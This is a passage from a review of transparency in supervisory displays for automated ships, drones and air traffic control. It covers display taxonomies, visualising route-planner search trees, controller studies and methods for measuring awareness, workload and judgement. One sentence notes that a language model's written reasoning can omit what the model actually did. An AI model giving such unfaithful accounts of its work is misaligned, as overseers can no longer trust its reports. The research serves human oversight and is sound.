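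A second argument is that the stages make a display easier to read. They are modelled on human information processing, so a screen divided the same way should match the steps a navigator would take anyway, and the navigator would not have to reorganise the information before using it.

This is plausible, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. Van de Merwe and colleagues recommend showing people a machine's processing stages, but the 17 experiments behind that advice compared displays with less information to displays with more. A proper test would put the same items on two screens, sorted by stage on one and by some other principle on the other. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 34 navigators, but it also tested the effect of transparency itself rather than the sorting.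 Berning's air traffic study came closer because it varied the order of presentation, but neither order was clearly better. The decision-first ship displays also fit poorly with the argument, because they reverse the human sequence and would lose much of the benefit if matching that sequence matters a great deal.

The argument for SAT is that a supervisor has to decide whether to intervene, and that decision depends mostly on what will happen if nobody does. SAT gives this information its own category, so a designer is unlikely to overlook it. The category may also lead the designer to add a calculation that the machine itself does not need. For example, a planner can choose the best route without calculating the probability that the other ship will follow the rules, but a supervisor would like to know that probability.

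The weakness of level 3 is that it combines projection and uncertainty, which may not have the same effect. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which a squad robot's predictions helped people understand and anticipate it, but information about its uncertainty did not help further. Chen and colleagues cite an air traffic study by Bass and co-workers (2013) in which uncertainty graphics helped, but projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy. The tasks were too different for these results to contradict each other, but the results are a good reason to treat projection and uncertainty as separate items on a display, whichever scheme the designer prefers.

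A supervised ship's display can be designed using more than one scheme. The stages are better for checking whether the display covers all of the computer's work, while SAT is better for checking whether it answers the supervisor's questions. A designer could sort the items by stage and then check that each layer includes its forecasts and their uncertainty. Lyons's teamwork model would add a check on who is supposed to act.

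### One level number, different contents

A practical drawback of classifying information by need is that the same item can meet several needs. The 2014 report, for example, lists the machine's past performance at both level 2 and level 3. It lists fuel at level 1 as part of a vehicle's condition and again at level 2 as a limit on the plan. Listing fuel twice is defensible, since the amount in the tank is a plain fact until someone compares it with what the journey requires, but it leaves each design team to decide which level the fuel gauge belongs to.

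Teams have graded transparency in different ways. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), which van de Merwe and colleagues cite on this point, compared four transparency models, including SAT and Lyons's.

Bhaskara's account of five early studies shows how large the differences can be. The designers broadly agreed that basic information comes first and the machine's reasoning second, but not on what should follow. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues on choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles, the third display showed participants the planner's uncertainties, such as the effect of fog on speed. In a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues, even the sparsest of three displays included the reasoning. The second added how well each plan was expected to succeed, and only the third added uncertainty. In a study of convoy routes that did not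 use SAT numbering, the step after reasoning added only the age of the report behind the recommendation. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues class that whole study as a test of level 2.

Inconsistency also occurs within single displays. Skraaning and colleagues found information that designers had assigned to one SAT level but presented at another, or at more than one. They found inconsistencies even between displays from the laboratory that created the model. The squad robot is a likely example. Its level 1 display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, and its level 2 display added the main motive behind the robot's actions. By the model's definitions, both look like reasons. An experiment that compared the two displays would underestimate the benefit of showing reasons, because participants who saw the level 1 display would already have one.

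Skraaning and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it was premature to regard SAT as either verified (designers had expressed the model consistently in their displays) or validated (the model predicted how people would perform). Inconsistent displays make the model harder to validate. If level 3 improves performance in one experiment but not in the next, the model may be wrong, or "level 3" may have meant different things in the two experiments.

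In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had 22 students supervise two kinds of automation, an assistant that recommended uncrewed vehicles for a task and a system that kept a vessel on a set path. For the assistant, SAT level 1 gave a ranked recommendation, and level 2 added the calculation behind it. For the vessel, level 1 only displayed abnormal values, without proposing an action, and level 2 added an analysis to help with diagnosis. Level 1 therefore belongs to decision selection for the assistant but is closer to information acquisition for the vessel. Xu and colleagues report a benefit from moving up to level 2, but every participant worked with both systems, so the result combines the effects of explaining a recommendation and helping to interpret abnormal readings.

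## Showing how an algorithm reached its answer

Designers have to get information out of the software before they can sort it on a display, whichever scheme they use. This is fairly easy for information acquisition, because a navigator can read a list of detected ships as it stands. It is harder for information analysis and decision selection. A navigator planning a turn might weigh two or three options, while route-planning software may compare thousands of route fragments, most of which no person would bother to consider. A designer can disclose those steps, but it isn't obvious that a supervisor will understand or want them.

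### Reading the search tree out of a route planner

Zou and Borst (2025) worked out how to display the inner workings of more than ten algorithms that find short routes around obstacles in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*. The algorithms look very different, but they all build a *search tree*, a branching set of partial routes that grows from the starting point until one branch reaches the target. The user normally sees only that branch, not the other partial routes the algorithm explored.

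A classic algorithm called A* shows how such a tree grows. It divides the map into a grid and gives each square it reaches a score:

*score = length of the route so far + estimated distance still to go*

At each step, A* takes the waiting square with the lowest score, checks its neighbours, and links each new neighbour back to that square. If it later finds a shorter way to a square, it replaces the old link. Once it reaches the target, it follows the links back to the start to get the route.

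To save memory, the program normally keeps only the current links, so the history is lost unless someone stores it. The simple way is to copy the whole tree at every step. Another method stores less data by recording only the new links at each step and rebuilding the trees later if a user asks for them. Zou and Borst timed both methods on about 230,000 route-finding problems. The table gives the average times for one set of computer-game maps, as multiples of the time the algorithm needs to find the route. A* and Theta* search on a grid, while RRT and RRT* sample points at random.

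| Algorithm | Copying every tree during the search | Recording only new links | Rebuilding every tree afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 69.0 | 0.20 | 30.3 |
| Theta* | 26.9 | 0.09 | 12.6 |
| RRT | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| RRT* | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

On these figures, if A* takes a tenth of a second to find a route, copying every tree adds about seven seconds. Recording the new links adds only 0.02 seconds, so the operator gets the route almost at once. A full replay is ready about three seconds later. The sampling algorithms slow down less because they generally build fewer branches and spend longer on each one.

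A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter to a ship with 18 minutes of planned track, but it could matter a good deal to a system that reroutes many drones around an airport, the application Zou and Borst have in mind.

### Six levels of disclosure

Zou and Borst arranged the information into six levels, each including everything from the level before. Like the decision-first ship displays, the levels start with the answer and work back towards the process.

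Level 0 shows only the final route. Level 1 adds the area in which the algorithm is allowed to search. If a drone's battery limits its route to a length *L*, for example, the drone can use only those points for which

*distance from start to point + distance from point to target ≤ L*

and these points form an ellipse around the start and the target. Level 2 adds the grid or the random points that the algorithm uses to break this area up. Level 3 marks the points it explored, and the user can click on one to see how much longer a route through it would be, which helps to answer the question "why not go that way?" Level 4 draws the search tree, and Level 5 replays the whole search as an animation with a slider.

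To find out what people learn from these levels, Zou and Borst recruited 40 staff and students at Delft University of Technology who had no in-depth knowledge of such algorithms. One group studied Theta*, a relative of A* that checks for a clear line of sight so that it can straighten routes by cutting across the grid. The other group studied Informed RRT*, which doesn't use a grid. It picks random points, grows the tree towards them, and reconnects nearby branches where this shortens a route. After finding a route, it samples only the area where a better one could lie.

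Participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the algorithm reacted. At each level they answered the same eight questions, such as whether the algorithm always finds the shortest route and what its main disadvantage is. Zou and Borst left out Level 0 because people in trial runs had trouble finishing in time.

| Level | What it adds | Correct answers, Theta* | Correct answers, Informed RRT* |
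|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Final route | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1 | Search area | 32% | 47% |
| 2 | Grid or random points | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | Explored points | 44% | 57% |
| 4 | Search tree | 49% | 61% |
| 5 | Replay of the search | 54% | 63% |

Understanding improved with each level but started low. Two of the questions were true-or-false and six had four possible answers, so someone who guessed every time would average 31%. The Theta* group scored about that at Level 1, although participants could also decline to answer. Even with the full replay, both groups got more than a third of the questions wrong.

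Moving up a single level never made a statistically significant difference to the number of correct answers. With Theta*, participants answered significantly more questions correctly at Levels 4 and 5 than at Level 1. With Informed RRT*, they did so only at Level 5. Some of this gain may come from practice, because everyone went through the levels in the same order and saw the same questions five times. A group that spent the whole session at Level 1 would have shown how much people learn just by playing with the algorithm.

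Average confidence also rose on a scale from 0 to 100, from 58 to 75 for Theta* and from 57 to 73 for Informed RRT*. People became more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. This is a bit worrying for the design of supervisor displays, since a supervisor who wrongly believes they understand the planner may be less inclined to check it.

### Levels that confused people

Some of the added information made people's answers worse. At Level 2, participants studying Theta* saw a grid and a route that did not follow the grid's lines, and could not work out how the two were related. Before that, some had assumed that the algorithm explored the corners of obstacles, which was wrong but fitted what they could see. Informed RRT* was confusing in a similar way, because some points in the tree did not match the random points on the screen.

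Levels 4 and 5 caused a different mistake. The display marked each point that Theta* had explored by colouring in its whole grid square, although the algorithm considers only one point in each square. Several participants concluded that it was examining regions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In the replay, the current square also seemed to jump around the map, so some people thought that Theta* was choosing at random. It was always taking the square with the lowest score, but the display did not include that rule, and a line of text explaining it would probably have helped more than the animation did.

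Informed RRT* proved much easier to understand than the grid-based algorithm, although Zou and Borst had expected it to be harder because its behaviour is random and its tree looks messy. They suggest that scattered random points make the strategy obvious, while an orderly grid reveals little about how the algorithm uses it.

Another possible reason is that the questions were easier to answer for Informed RRT*. One of them asked whether the algorithm always finds the same route in the same situation. One counterexample is enough to answer no for Informed RRT*, but repeated identical routes can't fully prove that the answer for Theta* is yes. Zou and Borst acknowledge this difference for that question. It would still be a mistake to choose a planner mainly because its display is easy to follow. Sampling algorithms such as Informed RRT* can get stuck in narrow passages, which is a serious weakness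 for a ship in a crowded channel.

They recommend dropping Levels 2 and 3 as separate steps. The Level 4 search tree already contains most of that information, and producing it takes much less computation than the replay because the software has to rebuild only the last tree.

### Operational, domain and engineering transparency

People who could explain a search tree might still have no use for one at work. In their 2026 taxonomy, Zou and Borst separate the information that helps someone judge a solution from the information that explains how the software found it:

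- *Operational transparency* covers the solution, its purpose and its expected outcome, which is much the same ground as the SAT model. On the self-steering ship, this would include the planned turn and the predicted passing distance.
- *Domain transparency* covers the limits that the outside world places on any solution, whether a person or a machine proposes it. Shallow water and the ship's turning ability would belong here.
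- *Engineering transparency* covers the solutions the algorithm explored, the costs it gave them, and the steps of the computation.

They drew up twenty display elements on this basis for someone supervising automated drone traffic around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. Twelve licensed air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts, from Europe and China, rated how useful each element would be. In the simplest scenario, one medical drone crossed near the runway as a crewed aircraft came in to land. A more complex one had several drones, and in a third the automation failed to find any route.

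Both groups rated operational elements significantly higher than engineering ones. One controller wanted to know the reason for a route and its disadvantages, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." More than a quarter of the controllers would never want the algorithm's inner workings on the screen. Interest in engineering information fell further in the complex scenario, where respondents worried about having too much to read. It rose when the automation failed, and several people then wanted anything that might reveal the cause.

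The groups differed on some details. Drone experts liked to see the probability that two aircraft would come too close, while controllers preferred the predicted location and distance. One controller explained that "ATC does not control considering probability." Showing the uncertainty of every forecast might therefore give controllers a number they would ignore.

Zou and Borst also asked participants to sort the elements into groups, without telling them about the three types of transparency. Their groups resembled the taxonomy's, with one for expected outcomes, one for solutions and the limits on them, and one for internal processes. The main surprise was that participants put the system's goals with its internal processes, next to the costs, whereas the taxonomy treats goals as operational. The participants' choice is reasonable, because a planner's goals are in practice whatever its cost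 formula rewards.

The survey measured what participants expected to find useful, without having them supervise any traffic. The evidence on failures is particularly thin because participants rated the failure scenario from written descriptions alone. That failure was also obvious, since there was no route, so we can't tell from the survey what people would want to see in a less obvious one, such as the boat missing from the ship's detections.

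### ARTIMATION

Two European research projects went further and showed explanations to air traffic controllers. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, ARTIMATION, in which software used a genetic algorithm to propose ways to keep aircraft apart. The algorithm starts with a collection of candidate solutions, each a complete set of trajectories for the aircraft involved. It scores them on how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns the controller must order. It then keeps mostly the best candidates, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats the process many times.

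The project compared three displays. The "black box" showed the chosen trajectories, the instructions to give each pilot, in order, and the smallest distance between aircraft. The heat map added the trajectories the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. The storyboard instead presented the solution as a series of steps, along with a less efficient alternative and a "limit" solution that showed what the controller would have to do after waiting.

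The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training (the paper's abstract gives slightly different numbers for the two groups). For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, and drew the solution they would use.

Participants found the bare solution significantly more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard, and understood it better than the storyboard. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred it. Among the students, six favoured it for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard. The experts preferred the bare solution mainly for its speed, but also found it simple and close to the tools they already used. Some participants worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar. Experts were reluctant to adopt any solution that was not their own, because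 they might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong.

More surprisingly, the explanations did not make people feel that they understood the algorithm better. On a five-point scale, experts rated their understanding of how it had produced its advice lower with the heat map (3.5) and the storyboard (3.2) than with the black box (4.0), though the differences were not statistically significant. Hurter and colleagues also recorded brain activity as a measure of immediate acceptance. It showed a slight trend in favour of the storyboard, but the interviews are more convincing.

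The controllers did see a use for explanations in training, where there is time to study them, and in less urgent planning work. Two of them warned that trainees who were introduced to the tool too early might copy its strategy before developing their own.

The published results do not establish that controllers need only the answer. They cover opinions and acceptance, so they do not show which display would best help someone reject a bad solution. A display that takes longer to read will always look worse if the reader never has to use it to catch an error.

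### MAHALO and the solution space

The second project, MAHALO, varied both the explanation and the advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested 34 controllers and analysed data from 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received advice that matched their own habits, the group's habits, or a calculated optimum that ignored both.

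The simplest display drew a line for the advised heading. The next added a *solution space diagram*, in which each point stands for a combination of heading and speed open to an aircraft. The software works out which combinations would bring the aircraft too close to another and colours them red. If the advised heading falls outside the red zone, it is safe, and its distance from the edge gives an idea of the margin for error. The fullest display added a text explanation that included the separation the advice was meant to achieve.

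Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no significant overall effect of transparency, and the trend was in the opposite direction. The effect depended partly on the type of advice. In one Italian scenario, more transparent displays increased agreement with the group's solution but reduced agreement with the personal and optimal ones.

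Their explanation is that the richer displays made it easier to see how much separation the software intended to leave. In the Swedish sessions, the optimal advice aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. A controller who normally leaves much less can see from the text that the turn is larger than they would choose, and reduces it. Controllers whose own margins were close to the optimal advice generally responded as well or better when the display showed more, while the others tended to respond worse. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, half of the controllers with margins close to the advice left the intended separation unchanged, while the typical controller among the others changed it by 2.6 miles.

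These comparisons were numerous and involved only seven to nine people per group, so the pattern is suggestive at best. But the reasoning behind it is sound. If a display reveals that the advice does not suit the person who must carry it out, acceptance *should* fall. Westin and colleagues conclude that the aim of transparency should be an informed decision rather than agreement. Designers who use acceptance rates to choose between displays risk favouring the one that reveals the least.

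### Records and reconstructions

These displays all explain how the software reached its answer, but they differ in how closely the explanation matches what the software did. A supervisor who finds an error in the displayed analysis needs to know whether the error is in the software or only in the display.

The search tree gives the most faithful picture of how the algorithm reached its answer, because its links are the ones the algorithm used to build the route. It can still mislead in places, as the coloured grid squares did. When a user clicks on an explored point, the route shown from that point to the target is only an estimate, because the algorithm never searched that part.

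ARTIMATION's heat map also comes from the real search, but it loses more information. The software blurs the explored trajectories and adds them together, so the map does not show which ones belonged to the same solution. For example, a left turn for one aircraft may be safe only if another aircraft also turns, and two separate green areas cannot show this. An area without colour may be one that the algorithm never tried.

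The solution space diagram in MAHALO describes the traffic, not the software's reasoning. The model of the group's habits took images of the diagram as input and matched each to one of sixteen turns, but seeing the same image does not tell the controller how the model made the match. The optimal advice came from a method that treats aircraft as if they repelled each other, with a learning program adjusting its settings. The researchers derived the personal advice from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions, because there was too little data to train a model. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an account of the same project, therefore calls the diagram "domain transparency" and reserves "agent transparency" for the text.

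The background of Berning's air traffic display shows where an aircraft could safely turn, but the rerouting algorithm divides that space into cells and considers only certain times and headings. With large cells, the algorithm can miss a gap that is plainly visible on the screen. Its map of the safe space approaches the displayed one only as the cells get smaller. A controller who saw only the background might think the algorithm had rejected the gap for a good reason.

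A diagram calculated independently of the algorithm is very useful for checking it. If the planner has a fault, its search tree will reproduce the fault, while the diagram may expose it. The diagram probably serves a supervisor better when the question is whether a turn is safe. The search tree is more useful to someone who already knows that the turn is bad and wants to find out why.

Neural networks are much harder to display because they have no search tree to read out. A network turns its inputs into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers rarely mean anything to an operator. Researchers therefore often build an approximate explanation afterwards. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs.

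Suppose a network on a ship classifies vessels, and LIME attributes the label "fishing vessel" mainly to low speed. The network may have relied on the size of the radar echo instead, if small vessels in the examples also tended to be slow. LIME's formula could match the network's answers in nearly every nearby case and still give the wrong reason. Zou and Borst cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who warns that such explanations may not reflect how the original model works and recommends that high-stakes applications use models people can inspect directly where possible. Other critics would call the results "observations", since they only describe the network's behaviour from outside.

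A language model's written reasoning is not a dependable record either, because it can leave out what the model did.

A single ship may well need both kinds of display. If its planner adds up a cost for each candidate route, as in Jose and colleagues' study, the screen can show the actual costs. If a neural network identifies vessels in camera images, the screen can show the image and the label, but any explanation of the label will be a reconstruction. Methods that highlight the pixels that most influenced the network may help an engineer diagnose an error, but a supervisor who doubts that the vessel is fishing would do better to look at the image.

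## How experiments compare transparency levels

Researchers measure performance because people's opinions of a display don't show whether they supervise a system better with it. They give people a task, usually in a simulator, and change the display while keeping the task the same. In a ship experiment, they might present a series of encounters, have the computer plan a bad turn in some of them, and count how many bad turns people notice with each display.

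Each participant can use all the displays or only one. If everyone uses every display, the experimenter can compare each person with themselves, so differences in navigators' skill matter less. The drawback is that people remember what they learned from earlier displays. Someone who has spent an hour with the fullest display has a good idea of how the computer chooses its turns, and may do well with the sparsest display because of it. Varying the order spreads the effect of practice across the displays but doesn't remove it.

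In *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang had 48 people supervise a simulated drone and gave each person only one of three displays, because people in trial runs had confused the features of one display with those of another. This left 16 people per display, and differences between people can easily hide an effect in groups of that size. Heart rate, for example, rose by 3.7% on average with the best display and by about 6% with the other two, but it varied so much from person to person that the difference was not significant.

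Practice affected the results even in this experiment, as it may have in Zou and Borst's tests of route planners. Over four flights, participants reported less and less workload and answered more questions about the drone correctly.

### Why adding one layer at a time is ambiguous

All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had a *cumulative design*, in which each display adds to the one before. In an invented example, such an experiment tests three of the eight possible ship displays, and people catch 50% of the computer's errors with the decision layer, 60% with decision and analysis, and 70% with all three layers. The last ten-point gain is the effect of adding the acquisition layer to the other two, and the layer might add more or less without them.

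That is only true for people who already have the analysis layer. The experiment left out the display that combines decision with acquisition, and the three results it did obtain are compatible with very different results for that one:

| Errors caught with decision + acquisition | What this would mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | The acquisition layer helps only people who can also see the analysis |
| 60% | Each layer adds ten points, either because of its content or because there is more on the screen |
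| 70% | The acquisition layer is enough, and the analysis layer adds nothing once people have it |

In the last case, a designer could remove the analysis layer and the less crowded screen would work just as well, but the cumulative experiment would not reveal this.

A related problem is that the only display with the acquisition layer is also the fullest one. People may do better with it because they can see what the computer has detected, or because a busier screen makes them look longer or suggests that the experimenter expects careful checking. A useful layer can also fail to help if it is added to a screen already so full that nobody finds it.

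### A design that separates the stages

A *factorial design* tests every combination of layers, so in this case it uses all eight displays. Each layer is present in four of them and absent from the other four, which gives a simple estimate of its effect:

*effect of acquisition = average result of the four displays with it − average result of the four without it*

The design also shows whether the effect of one layer depends on another.

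Even this average doesn't fully separate the effects of content and quantity, because the four displays with the acquisition layer have two layers on average and the four without it have only one. The experimenter should also compare displays with the same number of layers. If only quantity matters, performance should be equal across the three displays with one layer, and equal across the three with two. This comparison is still imperfect because some layers add more information than others. The acquisition layer, for example, marks every object in sight. One remedy is an extra control display that adds a similar amount of useless information, such as the cargo of each nearby ship.

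Having each person use all eight displays takes a long time. If the experimenter wants 24 decisions with each display to measure how well people judge the computer's plans, each person makes 8 × 24 = 192 decisions. At a minute each, that takes more than three hours, not counting training or breaks, so it probably requires two sessions.

If each person uses only one display instead, 16 people per display requires 128 people, which is feasible because the experiments in the 2022 review had between 10 and 176 participants. For any one layer, 64 people would have it and 64 would not, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. The same 128 people test all three layers, so the factorial design needs fewer people than it might seem to. It is much less suited to testing whether the acquisition layer helps more when the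 analysis layer is also present. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the acquisition layer's effects with and without the analysis layer would take about four times as many people, or 512, and a study is unlikely to recruit that many navigators.

A smaller version keeps the decision layer on every screen and varies only the other two layers. It needs four displays, one more than the usual cumulative experiment, and 96 decisions if each person uses all four. It can't measure the decision layer's effect, but it would fill the gap in the table above.

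### Testing awareness with questions

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, a report from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes the procedure. The experimenter freezes the simulation at random moments, blanks the screens, and asks the participant about the situation at that instant. The questions cover perception, understanding and projection. On a ship, they might be "where are the other vessels?", "which one is on a collision course?" and "how far away will it pass?" The experimenter marks each answer right or wrong, allows a margin of error for some quantities, and counts unanswered questions as wrong.

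SAGAT has the best record of any measure of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from 14 reviews. In one, SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that had used it as intended. These figures are probably somewhat high, since the expected difference may not always exist and studies that find nothing are harder to publish. Evidence is mixed on whether SAGAT's freezes disturb people. One review found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that checked, but EUROCONTROL considered the interruptions too disruptive for its simulations.

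SAGAT poses a difficulty for transparency research because it tests memory. EUROCONTROL argues that awareness is partly knowing where to find information, and that memorising something permanently on the screen may be a waste of effort. If a ship display always shows the passing distance, the supervisor has less reason to remember it and could score worse on SAGAT despite working better.

The other difficulty is that the results depend on which questions the experimenter asks. If most of them concern the positions of other ships, the acquisition layer will look valuable, while questions about the next turn favour the decision layer. If the questions cover only the traffic, a supervisor can answer them all correctly without knowing that the computer has failed to detect a boat.

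### Why self-ratings can disagree

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to use. After the task, people rate their understanding of the situation, the demand it placed on their attention, and the supply of attention they had for it. The short version has one scale from 1 to 7 for each of these, and the long version has ten scales in total. The overall score is

*situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)*

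Only the first term measures what most people would call awareness. A display with more to read may increase demand, which lowers the score even if the supervisor understands the situation just as well.

In the flight-simulator study *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, the average SART score of pilots with little flying experience fell from 21.5 to 18.0 when they had to do a second task as well. Rated demand rose by 4.4 points and rated supply by 1.6, which together account for 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost. The other 0.7 or so came from lower ratings of understanding, a change that was not statistically significant.

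People also can't report what they have failed to notice. A supervisor who doesn't know about the small boat to starboard may rate their understanding six out of seven, but would get the SAGAT question about the number of nearby vessels wrong. A display that shows how uncertain the computer is can have the opposite effect. People may answer more questions correctly while feeling less sure of themselves, so their SAGAT scores rise and their SART scores fall.

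Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which greater transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. Like other self-ratings of awareness, SART usually matches objective tests poorly. Moens and colleagues report that it correlates with workload instead, and that people's ratings also depend on how well they think they performed. SAGAT is therefore the better guide to what people knew when the two conflict. SART is closer to a measure of how comfortable they felt, which still has some use because a supervisor who feels lost may take over a ship unnecessarily.

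### Workload, eye movements and time

Most experimenters measure mental workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based on ratings from 16 experiments. People rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They also compare the six in pairs and choose the more important one each time. There are 15 pairs, so

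*workload = sum of (rating × number of times chosen) ÷ 15*

A total workload score can hide which kind of demand changed. In one experiment in the 2022 review, workload rose with transparency, mainly because participants reported more physical demand. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical work. Low workload isn't always good either, because it can mean that a supervisor has stopped checking the computer's plans.

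Workload and situation awareness also affect each other's measurements. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with uncrewed vehicles. A display that makes an unrelated task easier could therefore improve awareness scores without explaining anything about the automation.

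Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, without interrupting them or relying on their opinions. It can show whether a supervisor looked at the sensor table but not whether they understood it, so Moens and colleagues treat it as a measure of perception only. A longer look could mean careful checking or a confusing symbol. In the 2022 review, one experiment found that people looked at the display longer when it was more transparent, and another found no difference.

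Pupils widen under mental effort, but they also respond to light. Zhang could not use pupil size in the drone experiment because participants kept looking from a dark screen to bright white paper. The same problem could arise if a display that shows more information is also brighter. Zhang did find a difference in blink duration, with longer blinks indicating lower workload. Blink duration did not correlate significantly with NASA-TLX scores, although both measures favoured the same display. Such disagreements are common enough to be the subject of *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019).

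Decision time is the easiest measure to record, but probably also the easiest to misinterpret. A supervisor may accept a proposed turn quickly because the display made it clear why the turn was a good choice, or because they didn't read the display. A display with more information also takes longer to read, which should slow decisions somewhat. Decision times are therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the decisions were right.

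### Better judgement or more agreement

*Accuracy of automation use* is how often a person accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. To measure it, the experimenter must include some incorrect recommendations, because otherwise a person who accepts everything would get a perfect score.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two ways a display can change a person's decisions. It assumes that each recommendation gives the person an impression of how good it is, and that the person accepts any recommendation whose impression exceeds some cutoff. Correct recommendations make a better impression on average, but their impressions overlap with those of incorrect ones. A display can help people by reducing this overlap, or it can just lower the cutoff, which makes people accept more recommendations of both kinds.

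Let *H* be the proportion of correct recommendations the person accepts and *F* the proportion of incorrect ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

The first quantity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and incorrect recommendations, and it is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative value means the person leans towards accepting.

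In the following invented example, a person uses each of three displays to judge 24 recommendations, 15 of which are correct. The third display gives no more information than the first, but it presents every recommendation very persuasively.

| | Low transparency | High transparency | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones accepted (*H*) | 12/15 = 0.800 | 13/15 = 0.867 | 14/15 = 0.933 |
| Incorrect ones accepted (*F*) | 5/9 = 0.556 | 2/9 = 0.222 | 7/9 = 0.778 |
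| *z*(*H*) | 0.842 | 1.111 | 1.501 |
| *z*(*F*) | 0.140 | −0.765 | 0.765 |
| d′ | 0.70 | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| c | −0.49 | −0.17 | −1.13 |
| All recommendations accepted | 17 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Right decisions | 16 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

For the low-transparency display, d′ = 0.842 − 0.140 = 0.70 and c = −½ (0.842 + 0.140) = −0.49. For the high-transparency display, d′ = 1.111 + 0.765 = 1.88 and c = −½ (1.111 − 0.765) = −0.17. With high transparency, the person is much better at telling good recommendations from bad ones and leans less towards accepting.

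Ranking these displays by agreement alone puts them in backwards order, with the persuasive display first at 21 acceptances and the high-transparency display last at 15. Looking only at correct recommendations is no better, because the persuasive display also ranks first on that measure. Its d′ is nearly the same as that of the low-transparency display, and the person makes exactly as many mistakes with it. With the persuasive display, though, most of those mistakes are acceptances of bad advice, which are usually the more dangerous kind on a ship.

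One person's 24 decisions are too few to be sure of any of this. The improvement in d′ from 0.70 to 1.88 has a standard error of about 0.83, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.5 to 2.8, and chance could explain it. Experimenters need to combine data from many people. They also need a rule for perfect scores, since *z*(0) is minus infinity. A common rule adds half an acceptance and half a rejection to each category before calculating the proportions.

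Another limitation is how often the advice was wrong. A ship's computer that made errors nine times in 24 would never be put into service, and people who see errors this often will probably stay more alert than a supervisor who sees one a year.

### When the better display also does more

Even an experiment with good measures and a clear result can fail to isolate transparency if the displays differ in other ways. The drone experiment that Kaber presents as a test of transparency in *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* has this problem. Participants who had never supervised a drone flew simulated surveillance missions in which they located targets, estimated distances, watched for abnormal readings and dealt with alarms. The "baseline" display imitated a commercial product, the "enhanced" one added features intended to increase transparency, and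 the "degraded" one removed some.

| Average result | Enhanced | Baseline | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix an alarm | 3.8 s | 6.4 s | 6.6 s |
| Time to put alarms in order of priority | 7.8 s | 11.3 s | 17.5 s |
| Time to notice an abnormal reading | 4.1 s | 9.8 s | 9.7 s |
| Time to report a distance | 9.4 s | 11.5 s | 12.9 s |
| Error in the distance | 0.8% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Time to report a target's coordinates | 10.3 s | 13.5 s | 14.8 s |
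| Error in the coordinates | 0 m | 90 m | 618 m |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 37 | 44 | 49 |

The enhanced display performed best on every measure. Workload did not differ significantly between the other two displays, but the results are otherwise about as clear as any in this field.

With the degraded display, participants found the target's coordinates by lining it up with the edges of the map by eye. The baseline display gave them gridlines. With the enhanced display, they clicked on a tool and then on the target, and the computer gave the coordinates. A similar tool measured distances. The error in the coordinates fell to zero because the computer did the measuring, so this result doesn't show whether participants understood the automation better.

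The baseline display showed each reading next to its normal range, and the operator had to compare the two. The enhanced display made the comparison itself and put a warning icon next to any reading that was out of range. People using it noticed faults in less than half the time. For alarms, the enhanced display highlighted the suggested solution and colour-coded the priorities, while users of the degraded display had to remember the priorities or look them up on paper.

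Zhang's classification supports this reading. Zhang lists seven differences between the enhanced and baseline displays, labeling three "usability" and four "usability and automation", but none "transparency". Zhang also attributes the benefit of the coordinates tool to its automation of information acquisition and analysis, which is a change in the level of automation.

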